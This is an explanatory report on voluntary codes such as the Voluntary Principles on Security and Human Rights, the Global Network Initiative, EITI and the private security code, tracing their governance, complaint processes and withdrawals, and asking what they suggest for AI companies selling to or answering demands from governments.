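# What voluntary codes on company dealings with governments reveal for AI

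## What these codes are and which dealings with governments they cover

A multistakeholder code is a voluntary standard for company conduct that companies and civil society groups write and run together, often with governments, investors or academics. Such codes exist for palm oil, clothing factories, coffee and much else. A few cover how a company should deal with a state, such as what an oil firm should do when the army guards its pipeline, or what an email provider should do when the police want to read a customer's messages. The two main ones are the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, which date from 2000 and apply mostly to oil, gas and mining, and the Global Network Initiative, which has covered internet and telecoms companies since 2008. There are also codes on the payments that oil, gas and mining companies make to governments and for private security firms.

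"Voluntary" here means that a company decides whether to join and can resign when it likes. While it is a member, it has to keep to the standard. In *The New Regulators* (2017), MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center counted 45 such codes that operate in more than one country, with over 9,000 companies between them. MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that began studying the field in 2010, sees the same three parts in all of them: a governing body drawn from several groups, a standard, and some means of assuring outsiders that members comply. A finer division into six parts makes the codes easier to compare.

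### The parts of a code

The Voluntary Principles are a few pages long and cover risk assessment, dealings with public security (the army and police), and dealings with private guards. Most of the provisions call for effort rather than results. Companies "should use their influence" to keep people credibly implicated in abuses from guarding company sites, and to ensure that troops use force only when strictly necessary and in proportion to the threat. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Governance Rules* (2024) also state that neither the principles nor the rules create a binding obligation under international or domestic law.

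Companies must do more than sign these codes to join. A company new to the Voluntary Principles enters as an "engaged company", without a vote, and works through an implementation plan before it becomes a full participant. Under the Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter*, last revised in April 2024, an authorised representative signs a statement of commitment, the staff look into the applicant, and the board votes. The private security code has the strictest entry requirement. The *Articles of Association* of ICoCA, which oversees that code, make membership conditional on certification to a security standard that its board recognises.

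Member groups, or constituencies, divide the seats on the governing body. The Global Network Initiative's board has up to thirteen: six for companies, three for non-governmental organisations (NGOs), two for academics, one for investors and one for an independent chair. Serious decisions, such as whether a company complies or has to leave, need two thirds of the full board and at least half of every constituency. The six companies cannot reach the required nine votes on their own, even with the chair, but four company directors can block a decision by voting no, and so can the single investor. The Voluntary Principles have a higher threshold. When members cannot agree, a vote passes only with three quarters of those present in each of three "pillars" (governments, companies and NGOs). A company facing expulsion therefore survives if more than a quarter of the companies present take its side.

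The people a code is meant to protect rarely sit on its governing body. MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center could determine the membership of 44 governing bodies. Of these, 43 included both industry and civil society, and six included members of affected populations.

The codes differ in how members check whether a company keeps its commitments. The lightest check is a report that the company writes about itself. Members of the Voluntary Principles file one with the other members every year, and the secretariat publishes an anonymous summary. The *Voluntary Principles Participation Criteria* (2021) also commit each member to some public reporting. The Global Network Initiative adds an independent assessment of the company's procedures and a set of actual cases. The company picks the assessor from a list that the initiative accredits and negotiates the fee. The initiative's public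 *Assessment Reports* aggregate the cases and leave some anonymous, on the ground that companies need room to keep resisting overbroad government demands. ICoCA can send reviewers into the field.

A grievance mechanism lets people who have been harmed complain and seek a remedy. It is the part that codes most often lack. Only 40% of those in the 2017 survey had any complaints process. ICoCA takes complaints from individuals who allege specific harm, reviews whether the security firm's own procedure is fair, and can recommend that the firm put things right, but it cannot impose an award. The Global Network Initiative promises in its charter to set up a complaints procedure suited to its size. Until that exists, it forwards each complaint to the company concerned.

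Finally, codes have few sanctions other than loss of membership, and one in five codes in the survey lacked even that power. The Voluntary Principles can expel a company, but the process is long. Another member or the secretariat reports the lapse, and the steering committee writes to the company and sets a deadline, usually six to 24 months away. If nothing improves, the full membership can vote to declare the company "inactive", and it loses its vote and its place in meetings. After two years of inactivity, the committee may recommend expulsion. Expelling a company by this route takes at least two and a half years from the first letter, and the company may reapply twelve months later.

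### Three relations between a company and a state

Nearly all the problems these codes address arise from three kinds of dealings between companies and governments, and each kind puts the company in a quite different position.

In one kind of dealing, the state makes a demand of a company. For example, the police order an email provider to hand over a journalist's messages, or a ministry orders a phone network to shut down on election day. The company may lose its licence or put its local staff at risk if it flatly refuses a legal order. But it can still read the order narrowly, ask for it in writing, contest it in court, or reconsider whether to store data in that country at all.

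In another, the state's forces protect the company's site. For example, soldiers guard a copper mine, the company pays for their fuel and lodging, and one day they fire on villagers who have blocked the road. Nobody ordered the company to do anything to the villagers, and it had no command over the soldiers, but it did have money, equipment and regular access to the officers. The Voluntary Principles recognize that host governments may require or expect companies to help pay for public security. They ask companies to use their access to hold regular meetings, pass on their human rights policies, report credible allegations of abuse to the authorities and, where appropriate, press for an investigation.

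In the third relation, the company sells to the state. For example, a foreign ministry hires a security firm to guard its embassy in a war zone, or an army buys software. The company can turn the contract down or write conditions into it, which it cannot do with a court order, but the state can go to a competitor.

The distinction matters because the advice for one relation often makes no sense in another. Telling a company to challenge an unlawful order in court is no help when the company signed the contract willingly and the use is legal. But one code can cover more than one relation. The Voluntary Principles are otherwise about guards, but one passage covers what a state does with equipment a company supplied. It asks companies that give equipment to soldiers or police to consider the risk beforehand, look at past incidents, and put controls in place against diversion or misuse.

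| Code | Year | Industry | Relation it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights | 2000 | Oil, gas, mining and other natural resources | State forces protect the company's site (also covers private guards) |
| Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) | 2003, announced 2002 | Oil, gas and mining | None of the three exactly: the company pays the state |
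| Global Network Initiative | 2008 | Internet, telecoms and other technology | The state makes a demand |
| International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers | 2010, with an oversight body from 2013 | Private security | The company sells to the state, where the client is a state |

EITI's members check whether what companies report paying to a government matches what the government reports receiving. According to UK EITI's *What is EITI?*, 55 countries take part. Unlike the other three codes, EITI places its obligations largely on countries, so its 2023 rules provide for suspending or delisting a state as well as ending a member's membership. Governments also sit on the governing bodies of the Voluntary Principles and the private security code. They have no constituency in the Global Network Initiative, the only one of the four codes that exists chiefly to help companies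 resist governments.

Only the private security code is about selling to governments, and only in part, since its members also work for private clients. It gives some of the responsibility to the buyer, because states that join ICoCA commit to promoting compliance with the code in their own contracting.

### Why codes and not laws

Legislation was the obvious alternative, but it faced three obstacles. One was that the government with the authority to regulate might be responsible for the abuse. If a European oil company has a field in a country under military rule, for example, the host state can regulate what happens there, but its army may be the one committing the abuse. MSI Integrity writes that in the 1990s host governments ["could not—or would not"](#) make or enforce laws against such harm.

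The home state could in principle regulate its own company's conduct abroad, but international human rights law does not generally require it to, and few home governments had given their companies much reason to behave differently there. The company might also operate in forty countries under forty sets of rules.

That left a treaty, and the UN attempted one. John Ruggie, the political scientist whom the UN later asked to find a way forward, describes the attempt in the introduction to his *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). An expert body drafted "Norms" that would have given companies, directly under international law, the same range of human rights duties that states accept when they ratify treaties. Business groups and human rights advocates fought bitterly over the draft, hardly any governments supported it, and the UN Commission on Human Rights declined to act.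 In 2005 the Commission set up Ruggie's mandate instead.

The codes filled a gap with whatever companies would agree to, and may not have filled it well. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) argues that governments should treat the existence of a code as a sign that a law is missing.

### The UN Guiding Principles

Ruggie's 31 Guiding Principles are now the common reference point for all of these codes, including those that predate them. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011, according to UNDP (2011), the UN's development agency. They create no new legal obligations. The principles rest on three pillars. States have a duty to protect people against abuse by others, including companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which goes beyond obeying local law and holds even where the state neglects its own duty. Victims need access to remedy,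 through courts or otherwise.

To meet its responsibility, a company carries out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for the harm its business does to people's rights. What it must then do depends on its connection to the harm. If it causes the harm, it should stop. If it contributes, it should end its contribution and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change what the wrongdoer does, to reduce any remaining harm. If it has not contributed but its product or service is directly linked to the harm through a business partner, which can be a state, Ruggie calls the situation "more complex". The company should then weigh its leverage, how much it depends on the relationship, how severe the abuse is, and whether leaving would itself hurt people. If it has no leverage and cannot get any, it should consider ending the relationship.

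The Principles fit the three relations unevenly. On demands, Principle 23 says that a company caught between local law and human rights should honour the rights as far as circumstances allow, and be able to show that it did. On sales, Principles 5 and 6 cover harm by the contractor, with states expected to oversee the companies they hire and promote respect for rights through contract terms. A supplier worried about what its government customer will do has to rely on the general rules about linked harm and leverage. Principle 30 applies to the codes themselves. Under it, every such initiative should ensure that effective grievance mechanisms are available, and forwarding complaints to the company concerned does little to meet that standard.

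### The question for AI

AI companies now deal with governments in two of the three ways at once. They hold records of what people type into their products, which police and security agencies can demand, and they sell models to armies and intelligence services. In 2026, the limits of that trade put Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in open dispute with the Pentagon. The Global Network Initiative has begun to distinguish the two kinds of dealings. Its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, published in October 2025, sorts government actions into five types, with binding law and court orders in one and government purchasing and use in another.

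Government demands and sales to governments may well need different rules. A company that resists a demand is usually defending its own user and can ask a judge whether the order is lawful. When a company sells a model to an army, there is no order to contest, and the people at risk are mostly strangers who never agreed to its terms of service. Any limit has to be in the contract or the product, and a rival may offer the same thing without the limit. Twenty-odd years of codes have produced a fair amount of experience with demands and with soldiers guarding company sites, but much less with sales. It is unclear how much of that experience carries over to AI, and whether competing AI companies would keep to a shared limit that a government wanted removed.

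## 2000 to 2012: oil and mining companies agree rules on working with armies and police

The Voluntary Principles came out of accusations against oil and mining companies in the 1990s. The companies were expanding into countries with weak governments or open conflict, where they relied on soldiers, police and armed guards to protect their sites. In Nigeria, campaigners accused Shell of supporting the government's execution of Ken Saro-Wiwa, a leading environmental activist in the Niger Delta. In Colombia, critics said BP used a rogue paramilitary group to protect its pipeline. *The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights Reach Adolescence* (Ramasastry, 2016) gives these two cases as background to the code. In Indonesia, the mining company Freeport-McMoRan and the oil company ExxonMobil faced accusations of complicity in abuses by their military guards, according to the campaign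 network Mines and Communities.

Bennett Freeman led the drafting for the US State Department. In *Testimony of Bennett Freeman* (2008), he told a Senate subcommittee that the companies had suffered damage to their reputations and, in some cases, faced lawsuits under the Alien Tort Claims Act, a US law that lets foreigners sue over violations of international law. He also acknowledged that Nigeria, Indonesia and Colombia mattered to US foreign policy and energy supply, and that the violence threatened the companies' ability to operate as well as people's rights.

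The US State Department and the British Foreign Office opened talks in February 2000 and published the Voluntary Principles that December. The Voluntary Principles Initiative lists seven companies as founders (BP, Shell, Chevron, Texaco, Conoco, Rio Tinto and Freeport-McMoRan), along with eight NGOs and an international federation of energy and mining unions. Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Principles for Oil and Mining Companies Welcomed* (2000) also names Enron among the companies in the talks, and classes two of the eight NGOs as business organisations.

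Neither list includes a government, company or campaign group from Nigeria, Colombia or Indonesia. The text was about how those countries' soldiers and police should behave, but their governments had not agreed to it.

The companies and the NGOs reached a bargain. As Freeman recalls in *The Voluntary Principles at 20*, the NGOs accepted that companies needed armed protection in dangerous places, and the companies accepted that human rights safeguards should govern how they got it.

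### How the principles apply to one mine

*The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights* (2021), the agreed text as republished by the Voluntary Principles Initiative, sets out rules on risk, public forces and private guards. In an invented case that shows how these rules fit together, a company is opening a gold mine in a province with an armed rebellion and wants the army to guard the site.

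Before it asks for soldiers or police, the company should assess the risks, including the risk that its own actions will make things worse. It should study past violence and the causes of the local conflict. It should also check the human rights records of the army, the police, any paramilitaries and local security firms, and whether the courts could hold a soldier to account. If it plans to supply vehicles or weapons, it should consider how the forces might misuse them. It should consult embassies, other companies and civil society groups that know the area, as well as the ministry of defence. If it learns that soldiers from the nearest battalion shot demonstrators two years ago and no court heard the case, it has a reason to ask for a different unit, or for fewer soldiers posted further from the village.

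The company then meets the ministry and the local commander. It should give them its human rights policy and "express [its] desire" that properly trained personnel provide security in line with that policy. It should use its influence to keep the men implicated in the earlier shooting away from the mine and to limit the use of force. It should also consult the villagers regularly about how the guards affect them, and encourage the government to let the public see the security arrangements.

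The Voluntary Principles do not require companies to have a written agreement with the army. Many companies sign a memorandum of understanding with the ministry anyway, and in 2016 the initiative published model clauses for such agreements (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Voluntary Principles on Security & Human Rights publishes model clauses for agreements*, 2016).

Six months later, soldiers fire on villagers who have blocked the road, and two people are wounded. The injured should get medical aid. The company should record any credible allegation of abuse, protect its sources, and report the allegation to the "appropriate host government authorities". It should urge an investigation where appropriate, follow the case, and press for a proper resolution. If the soldiers arrived in trucks lent by the company, the company should look into that too. But the authorities who receive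 the report belong to the same state as the soldiers, and the text doesn't require the company to tell the public.

The state can refuse at any of these points. The ministry can send the same battalion, keep the arrangements secret, or ignore the request for an investigation. The text does not say what a company should do then, such as whether to stop paying, suspend work or leave. The closest it comes is to suggest that companies in the same region "consider collectively raising" shared concerns with the host government and their home governments.

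The drafters deliberately left the wording vague. *Have the Voluntary Principles Realised Their Full Potential?* (Institute for Human Rights and Business, 2010), written by someone who had negotiated for Amnesty International, calls this "strategic ambiguity". A foreign company that tells an army how to behave can look as if it is interfering with the country's sovereignty, and what it can safely say differs from country to country. The paper concedes that, as a result, companies, governments and human rights groups had different ideas of what the text required.

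The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Summary of Voluntary Principles Implementation Efforts During 2012* describes a case in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq that shows the same dependence on the state. A company was to pay the regional interior ministry for guards, and it proposed that the ministry of natural resources administer the money. That ministry announced that it would write its own standard security agreement instead, and it had not finished when the company filed its report.

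The company has much more control over private guards, because it is their client. When it hires a security firm, it should review the firm's background, including earlier work for the host government, and write the principles into the contract where appropriate. The contract should let the company end the relationship if there is credible evidence of abuse. The guards may provide only preventive and defensive services.

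The Small Arms Survey (2011), a research project on weapons and armed violence, warns that the distinction between private and public forces is becoming less clear in many places. A company therefore cannot assume that hiring private guards will let it avoid an abusive army.

### Writing the principles into agreements with states

A company that negotiates before it invests can ask for more than goodwill. The best-documented case is the Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan pipeline, which a BP-led consortium of eleven companies built to carry oil 1,760 kilometres from Azerbaijan through Georgia to the Turkish coast. *The BTC Pipeline Case Study* (Smith 2004), which is detailed but was published by the consortium, describes the pipeline and its related oil and gas projects as the largest foreign investment in each of the three countries.

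In the first agreements, signed between 1999 and 2000, the three states promised to compensate the consortium if they disturbed the project's "economic equilibrium". Amnesty's UK section argued in May 2003 that this gave governments a financial reason not to enforce people's rights. A state that passed a stricter safety law might have to compensate the consortium. Amnesty also saw a serious risk to anyone who protested against the pipeline, and warned of a "rights-free corridor". Other NGOs lobbied the public lenders whose money the project needed. The consortium and the states responded with a series of further documents.

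| Date | Document | Who made the commitment | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | Joint Statement | The three states and the consortium | A shared commitment to several human rights standards, including the Voluntary Principles |
| July 2003 | Security protocol | The three states | Steps to keep people credibly implicated in abuse out of pipeline security; joint training and a joint security commission |
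| September 2003 | Human Rights Undertaking | The consortium alone | A promise not to use the project contracts against a state that regulates to protect human rights |
| October 2004 | Protocol with Georgia | Georgia and the consortium | Security in line with human rights undertakings; equipment for state forces |
| November 2007 | Protocol with Azerbaijan | Azerbaijan and BP | Standards on the use of force, hiring, training and monitoring |

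Smith calls the Joint Statement the first legal commitment to the Voluntary Principles, but the parties accept the principles only "in a manner consistent with our national laws". The states repeated this qualification in their July protocol, where they agreed to apply the principles within the framework of national legislation. If a country's law gives its police more freedom to shoot than the principles would, that wording lets the government follow its own law instead.

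The September undertaking is firmer, but it binds only the company. The Corner House's *BTC legal agreements*, a summary by a British campaign group that opposed the project's terms, explains that the host governments could cite the undertaking if the consortium demanded compensation. The consortium also agreed not to argue that local courts lacked jurisdiction over claims from people the project had injured. This helped a villager beaten by a soldier a little, but the undertaking gave the villager no new claim against the army. Amnesty welcomed the undertaking, but called it an after-the-fact correction and wanted future agreements to deal with these issues from the start.

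The later protocols were the most specific about the conduct of guards, but they took time. Badalova's *Azerbaijan Government and BP Sign Bilateral Security Protocol* (2007) reports that the protocol with Azerbaijan fulfilled a promise made in the Joint Statement four and a half years earlier. Alongside the Georgian protocol, the consortium agreed to supply the government's security personnel with vehicles, accommodation and other equipment worth $6 million, plus $1 million a year in maintenance, according to Civil Georgia's *BTC Co. Grants USD 46 Million to Georgia*. The company gained a human rights commitment, but it also became a supplier to the forces it was supposed to monitor.

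SOCAR Midstream's *BTC announces transition of operatorship* describes the later transfer of the pipeline's operation from BP to a subsidiary of SOCAR, Azerbaijan's state oil company. In Azerbaijan, at least, a state-owned company would then be responsible for pressing the state's own forces to behave.

BP took a different approach at Tangguh, its gas project in Indonesian Papua. Less than a year after the principles came out, it commissioned what Freeman calls the first comprehensive human rights impact assessment by any company. The parties to the project contract attached the Voluntary Principles as an annex. To avoid needing the army, BP trained local people as guards and wanted no troops or police stationed at the site, though some Indonesian security officials doubted that this could work, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *A test for big oil in Indonesia*. The police did become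 involved. BP describes field guidelines, agreed between the Indonesian oil and gas regulator and the police, that adopt the Voluntary Principles and the UN's restrictions on the use of force.

Freeman told the Senate that such agreements made the code partly mandatory, and cited Tangguh and the pipeline as examples. Both are BP projects, big enough that the host governments badly wanted them. They are good evidence that a state will sometimes sign, but weak evidence of what a smaller company could get or whether the soldiers followed the rules. Complaints about the pipeline included alleged breaches of the Voluntary Principles by its security personnel. The UK National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints about multinational companies, covers these allegations in its *Revised final statement on specific instance BTC pipeline*.

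### The dispute over who could belong

The founders launched the principles without agreeing how to run them. For more than five years, the principles had no common criteria for membership or reporting and no procedure for complaints.

This became urgent in early 2006, when the members decided to open the initiative to more companies, NGOs and host governments. Until then, a company or NGO could join only if its home government belonged, according to the CSRwire press release *Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights*. State-linked oil companies such as Petrobras of Brazil, Pertamina of Indonesia and Sinopec of China might now apply. But the annual meeting, or plenary, had failed to settle what members would have to do.

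Seven NGOs protested in a joint statement on 16 February: Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, Oxfam America, Human Rights First, International Alert, the Fund for Peace and Pax Christi. In Amnesty International's *NGO Response to the Voluntary Principles Participation Criteria* (2006), they gave the draft criteria "cautious" support but also asked for robust guidelines on how members should report, and an effective process for appointing panels to investigate members and recommend remedies. They wanted both working by 2007 at the latest, and wrote that progress on them would largely determine whether they could stay in the Voluntary Principles in the long term. Amnesty and Oxfam eventually left.

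The Voluntary Principles plenary adopted formal criteria for participation in Washington in May 2007. They covered minimum duties, a way to raise concerns about another member, and possible expulsion, according to CSRwire's *Voluntary Principles on Security & Human Rights Plenary adopts Formal Participation Criteria* (2007). Members previously had no agreed way to remove anyone.

The NGOs did not get their investigative panels. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Participation Criteria* (2021), a later version of the 2007 document, sets out a process that is closer to mediation:

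1. The member with a concern first tries to settle it with the other member directly.
2. If that fails, it sends a written statement to the steering committee, and the other member has 30 days to reply.
3. The committee decides within 60 days whether the concern rests on reliable information and whether talks would strengthen the initiative.
4. If so, the secretariat runs formal consultations, normally for up to six months.
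5. Either side can then take the matter to the plenary, which decides what to do.

Nobody in this process is responsible for investigating at the mine. A complaint has to allege a "sustained lack of efforts" to implement the principles, so a company whose guards have killed someone may still be in good standing if it has been trying to implement them. The documents stay confidential, and members agree that nobody may use an alleged failure to support a legal claim against a member. In a guide for victims, FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, explains that only members can raise a concern and advises victims to approach a member NGO. According to FIDH, expelling a member required the consensus of everyone except the two parties to the dispute. Under the initiative's rules, consensus means that no member present objects, so a single friendly company or government could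 have blocked an expulsion.

Freeman told the Senate in September 2008 that members still had no agreed reporting criteria, which made company reports inconsistent and the process less accountable. A meeting in Oslo in 2009 produced interim criteria and settled the terms on which governments could join. IHRB's *The Voluntary Principles at 10* (2010) credits "sheer exhaustion and cool pragmatism" for the agreement. By then the initiative had seven member governments, nine NGOs and 17 companies. Colombia had joined, but Nigeria and Indonesia had not, and FIDH's April 2021 list of members included neither.

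### A test of the complaints process

Oxfam America used the new process almost at once, complaining in 2007 about the American mining company Newmont and its Yanacocha gold mine in the Cajamarca region of northern Peru. Police and private guards protected the mine. According to *The Golden Rule* (2010), an article from the security industry association ASIS International, the complaint concerned protests in 2006 and the death of a farmer, Isidro Llanos Chavarría. It also covered allegations that a private security company working for Newmont had wiretapped, followed and threatened a prominent activist.

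The two sides spent two years in mediation. Newmont agreed to pay for an independent review of its security practices and to publish the main findings unedited. It published them in June 2009, in a summary by Costa (2009). According to Oxfam America's *Oxfam calls on mining company to respect human rights*, the review recommended that Newmont investigate abuses more rigorously, disclose its contracts with the police, and consider dropping one of its private security contractors. Oxfam called the case a "critical first test" of the complaints mechanism.

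The process gave an outsider access to Newmont's files and led to the publication of a critical summary, but this happened because Newmont agreed to the terms. The process could not make Newmont carry out the recommendations. If Newmont had refused to take part, the plenary could have considered declaring it inactive or expelling it, but was not required to do either.

### What members reported by 2012

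Routine checking relied on the annual reports. The rules bar members from quoting each other or passing documents to outsiders, and the public sees only an anonymous summary. By 2010, IHRB's writer thought this secrecy was indefensible and argued that companies could report under their own names without endangering staff or inviting lawsuits.

The summary for 2012 is the fourth to follow the common guidelines. All the companies said they used risk assessments, and all had some channel for reporting incidents to designated staff. Many now required contracts with private guards to mention the Voluntary Principles. Members had trained soldiers, police or guards in Colombia, Indonesia, Iraq, Libya, Peru and Tanzania, among other places. One company audited its security providers in Iraq every six months, and another met the Indonesian human rights commission eight times in the year.

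These reports are decent evidence that companies had built procedures, which few probably had in 2000. They are also useful where members admit to problems, because a company has little reason to invent those. One member reported difficulty engaging the Kurdish regional forces on firearms and human rights. Several recommendations concerned the host state, and one member noted that a company has limited options when a government resists.

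The reports are much weaker evidence about what happened to people living near the sites. The summary has no totals for shootings, injuries, investigations or prosecutions. Its stated purpose is to highlight good practice, and the members wrote the underlying reports about themselves. Without company names, a reader cannot compare companies, follow one from year to year, or check a claim with the villagers concerned. Training figures help little, as the former Amnesty negotiator complained in the article for IHRB, because they do not show whether the trained soldiers behaved differently.

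A case in Peru illustrates the difficulty. One company reported that state forces had killed five civilians in July 2012 during protests related to one of its projects. As the principles ask, it had urged the interior minister to complete an investigation and publish the results, as it had after a non-fatal police shooting in November 2011. The summary does not record whether the minister did either. Freeman's anniversary essay mentions police killing three protesters that same month over a planned gold mine in Cajamarca. These are probably the same events, but the summary names no company or site, so a reader cannot be sure or work out why the death counts differ.

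Some members knew this was a weakness. One recommendation for 2013 onward was that the initiative agree on a way to assure outsiders that members comply and a way to measure impact. Possible new members, especially governments, were increasingly asking for evidence that the principles worked. An unofficial group of volunteers had started to write performance indicators, and four companies had tried a set of indicators in Colombia with an NGO's help.

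Freeman believes that the principles have saved many lives. He argues that fatal incidents at members' sites became rare, and that most of the remaining ones involved smaller companies outside the initiative. He grants that this evidence is circumstantial. Member companies are also larger, richer and more exposed to lawsuits and bad publicity than the others, so they might have become more careful without a code. Some of the places that had prompted the code also became less violent for other reasons. By 2010 the war in the Indonesian province of Aceh had ended and the one in Colombia had become less intense. Nigeria, where the violence had worsened since 2005, would be the harder test, but the 2012 summary does not give it a section.

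## 2002 to 2017: codes in which governments took on duties themselves

The Voluntary Principles did little to constrain host governments, which could send whichever soldiers they liked because they had promised nothing. Governments did make commitments under two other codes of the period. Under the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), they publish what they earn from oil, gas and mining. In private security, they accepted duties as customers of armed guards, and a few later gave work only to firms that belonged to a code.

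### Checking a government's books against a company's

EITI deals with money that goes missing between an oil company and a national treasury. A company that publishes its payments on its own may annoy the ministry and lose the next licence to a rival that does not publish. If the state asks every company to report, none of them stands out for doing so.

A country that joins sets up a group of officials, companies and civil society organisations to decide which payments to cover. Each company then reports what it paid, each government agency reports what it received, and an outside firm, usually of accountants, compares the figures and asks about the differences. The results go into a public report.

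Suppose a country has three oil companies. These figures are invented, in millions of dollars:

| Company | Payment | Company reports paying | Government reports receiving | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Royalties and tax | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| B | Royalties and tax | 75 | 71 | 4 |
| C | Signing fee for a new licence | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Total | | 225 | 209 | 16 |

Company B shows the accountants a transfer of $4 million dated 30 December, which the treasury recorded in January, so no money is missing. Company C has a receipt for the full $30 million, but $12 million of that went into an account that the oil ministry controls and the treasury knew nothing about. Once the report is published, a journalist or a member of parliament can ask the minister what happened to the $12 million.

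The method only catches money that one side reports and the other doesn't. If Company A had also paid a minister $5 million in private, and both sides had left it out, the top row would still match. Reconciliation alone also would not show whether the government had sold a licence too cheaply or how it spent the proceeds.

EITI checks the countries themselves through validation, an assessment of whether a country has met each requirement of the EITI standard. A committee recommends a result and the international board decides. A country that falls short gets a list of corrective actions and a deadline. If it misses the deadline, the board can suspend it, order another validation, and eventually remove it. At a meeting in Bogotá in March 2017, the board suspended Azerbaijan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and the Solomon Islands, according to the Azerbaijani news agency APA.

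### Why Azerbaijan left

Azerbaijan had been one of EITI's keenest supporters. It proposed the 2008 UN General Assembly resolution on EITI, and its state oil fund won a 2007 UN public service award for its EITI work, as the Government of Azerbaijan (2017) pointed out when it withdrew.

The dispute was mainly over who inside Azerbaijan could question the figures. EITI's standard requires that civil society groups can take part, but the government was making it hard for independent groups to operate at all. Human Rights Watch (2017) recounts that EITI downgraded the country from full member to candidate in April 2015, and that in October 2016 the board gave it four months to remove the obstacles. According to EITI's board paper *Azerbaijan* (2017), the government had to stop requiring civil society groups to renew proof of their registration every two years, stop making them register grants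 with the Ministry of Justice, and stop making foreign donors register each grant.

The government changed some of its rules in January 2017. Human Rights Watch thought the changes superficial. In its *Decision on the suspension of Azerbaijan* (2017), the EITI board welcomed the steps but found that they did not fully meet its demands. A further validation was due to begin that July, and Meydan TV's *Azerbaijan in Loud Departure from Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* reported that EITI would have delisted the country if it had not made adequate progress by then. Azerbaijan withdrew before the validation began, on the day after the Bogotá meeting ended.

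In AZERTAC's *Azerbaijan considers EITI Board's decision as unfair*, the head of the state oil fund complained that EITI had moved far from its mandate of transparency in the extractive sectors. The complaint has some merit, since laws on NGO grants are only distantly related to royalties. But publishing a gap of $12 million achieves little if nobody can safely ask about it, and that same month Azerbaijan imprisoned Mehman Huseynov, a journalist who exposed high-level corruption.

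International lenders had promised to tie their support to EITI's guarantees, so leaving was supposed to have consequences. Eurasianet's *Azerbaijan, Dropping Out of Transparency Initiative, Issues Challenge to Foreign Investors* predicted that the lenders would have to keep that promise or put important energy projects at risk. APA reported that the president of one lender, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, criticised EITI's decision and told an interviewer that the bank was still "progressing" its financing for a $40 billion gas pipeline project. A government with gas that Europe wants could evidently leave without losing that lender's support.

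### Why the United States left

The United States withdrew from EITI on 2 November 2017 without first being suspended. It had announced in 2011 that it intended to join, and it became a candidate country in March 2014, according to Gould (2017), in *US Department of the Interior statement to the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative*. Gregory Gould, who ran the department's revenue office, told the board that carrying out EITI at home "does not fully account for the U.S. legal framework". Over the summer, the government had cited obstacles including tax reporting laws and the Trade Secrets Act, which restricts what officials may release about businesses, WGBH (2017) reported.

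US law keeps tax returns confidential, so the government can publish what a named company paid in income tax only if the company agrees. The government therefore needed the companies' consent to fill in part of its own column in the table.

The timing of the US withdrawal from EITI suggests that politics also mattered. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 called for a rule requiring oil and mining companies to disclose their payments to foreign governments and the US federal government. The industry opposed the rule and said that voluntary reporting under EITI was a good alternative, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching government* (2017). Congress and the president struck down the rule early in 2017. The US withdrew from EITI nine months later, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Statement on U.S. Government Withdrawal from EITI*.

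Both the rule and the American EITI programme covered payments to the US federal government, but only the rule covered what companies paid to governments abroad. American companies still had to report in other EITI countries, and African Energy's *US withdraws from implementing EITI* (2017) notes that Washington promised to keep supporting those countries' efforts. But the industry had cited a voluntary code as a reason not to have a law, and by the end of 2017 the United States had neither the rule nor the domestic programme. The securities regulator did not adopt a replacement rule until December 2020.

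### From Nisour Square to a code for armed guards

On 16 September 2007, guards from the American firm Blackwater opened fire in Nisour Square in Baghdad while protecting a State Department convoy. They killed 17 Iraqis, by the Iraqi government's count. Occupation-era rules shielded such contractors from Iraqi courts, and it was unclear whether US criminal law applied to guards who did not work for the Pentagon.

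Blackwater's guards were in Baghdad because the State Department was paying for them, whereas the army outside a mine takes orders from its own government. A government that is the customer can set conditions. The response to the killings came in three steps, and a different group took on duties in each.

The first step came in September 2008, when Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led a group of governments to agree the Montreux Document. It creates no new law but gathers the legal obligations that states already have over private military and security companies, whether they hire the companies, host their operations, or are their home country.

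The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, dated 9 November 2010, then covered the companies' own responsibilities under human rights law and the laws of war. Anne-Marie Buzatu, who led the supporting work for the Swiss government at a Geneva research centre, describes the process in *Towards an international code of conduct for private security providers*. Clients later began writing the code into their contracts, which she sees as a new way to bind private companies internationally.

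The third step, in September 2013, was ICoCA, an association to oversee the code. Governments, security firms and civil society groups each hold four of its 12 board seats.

### How a firm joins, and who checks it

Firms can join at three levels. A certified member has passed an outside audit. A transitional member has promised to. An affiliate accepts the code and some oversight, but need not become certified. The route to the top level runs like this:

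1. The firm applies, pays a joining fee, and goes through checks by the secretariat and the board.
2. If it isn't yet certified, it can enter as a transitional member. ICoCA evaluates its written policies, and the firm commits to certification by a fixed date. ICoCA (2024) gave NEC Security Services, part of a Ugandan state corporation, from August 2024 to the end of 2026.
3. An approved certification body audits the firm against a management standard for security companies, such as the international ISO 18788 or the American PSC-1. There were 14 approved bodies in May 2025, up from eight in 2023, according to board minutes from ICoCA (2025).
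4. ICoCA admits the firm as a certified member and goes on monitoring it. The firm later has to be certified again.

At the end of October 2025 the association had 177 firms, of which 85 were certified, 22 transitional and 70 affiliates, according to the annual report from ICoCA (2025). By April 2026 it had 189, more than half of them certified, according to minutes from ICoCA (2026). The secretariat told the board that serious problems rarely come up at recertification because it has been watching the firms all along. That may be so, but checks that were not very searching would also find few serious problems. Outside researchers have studied whether certified firms treat people better.

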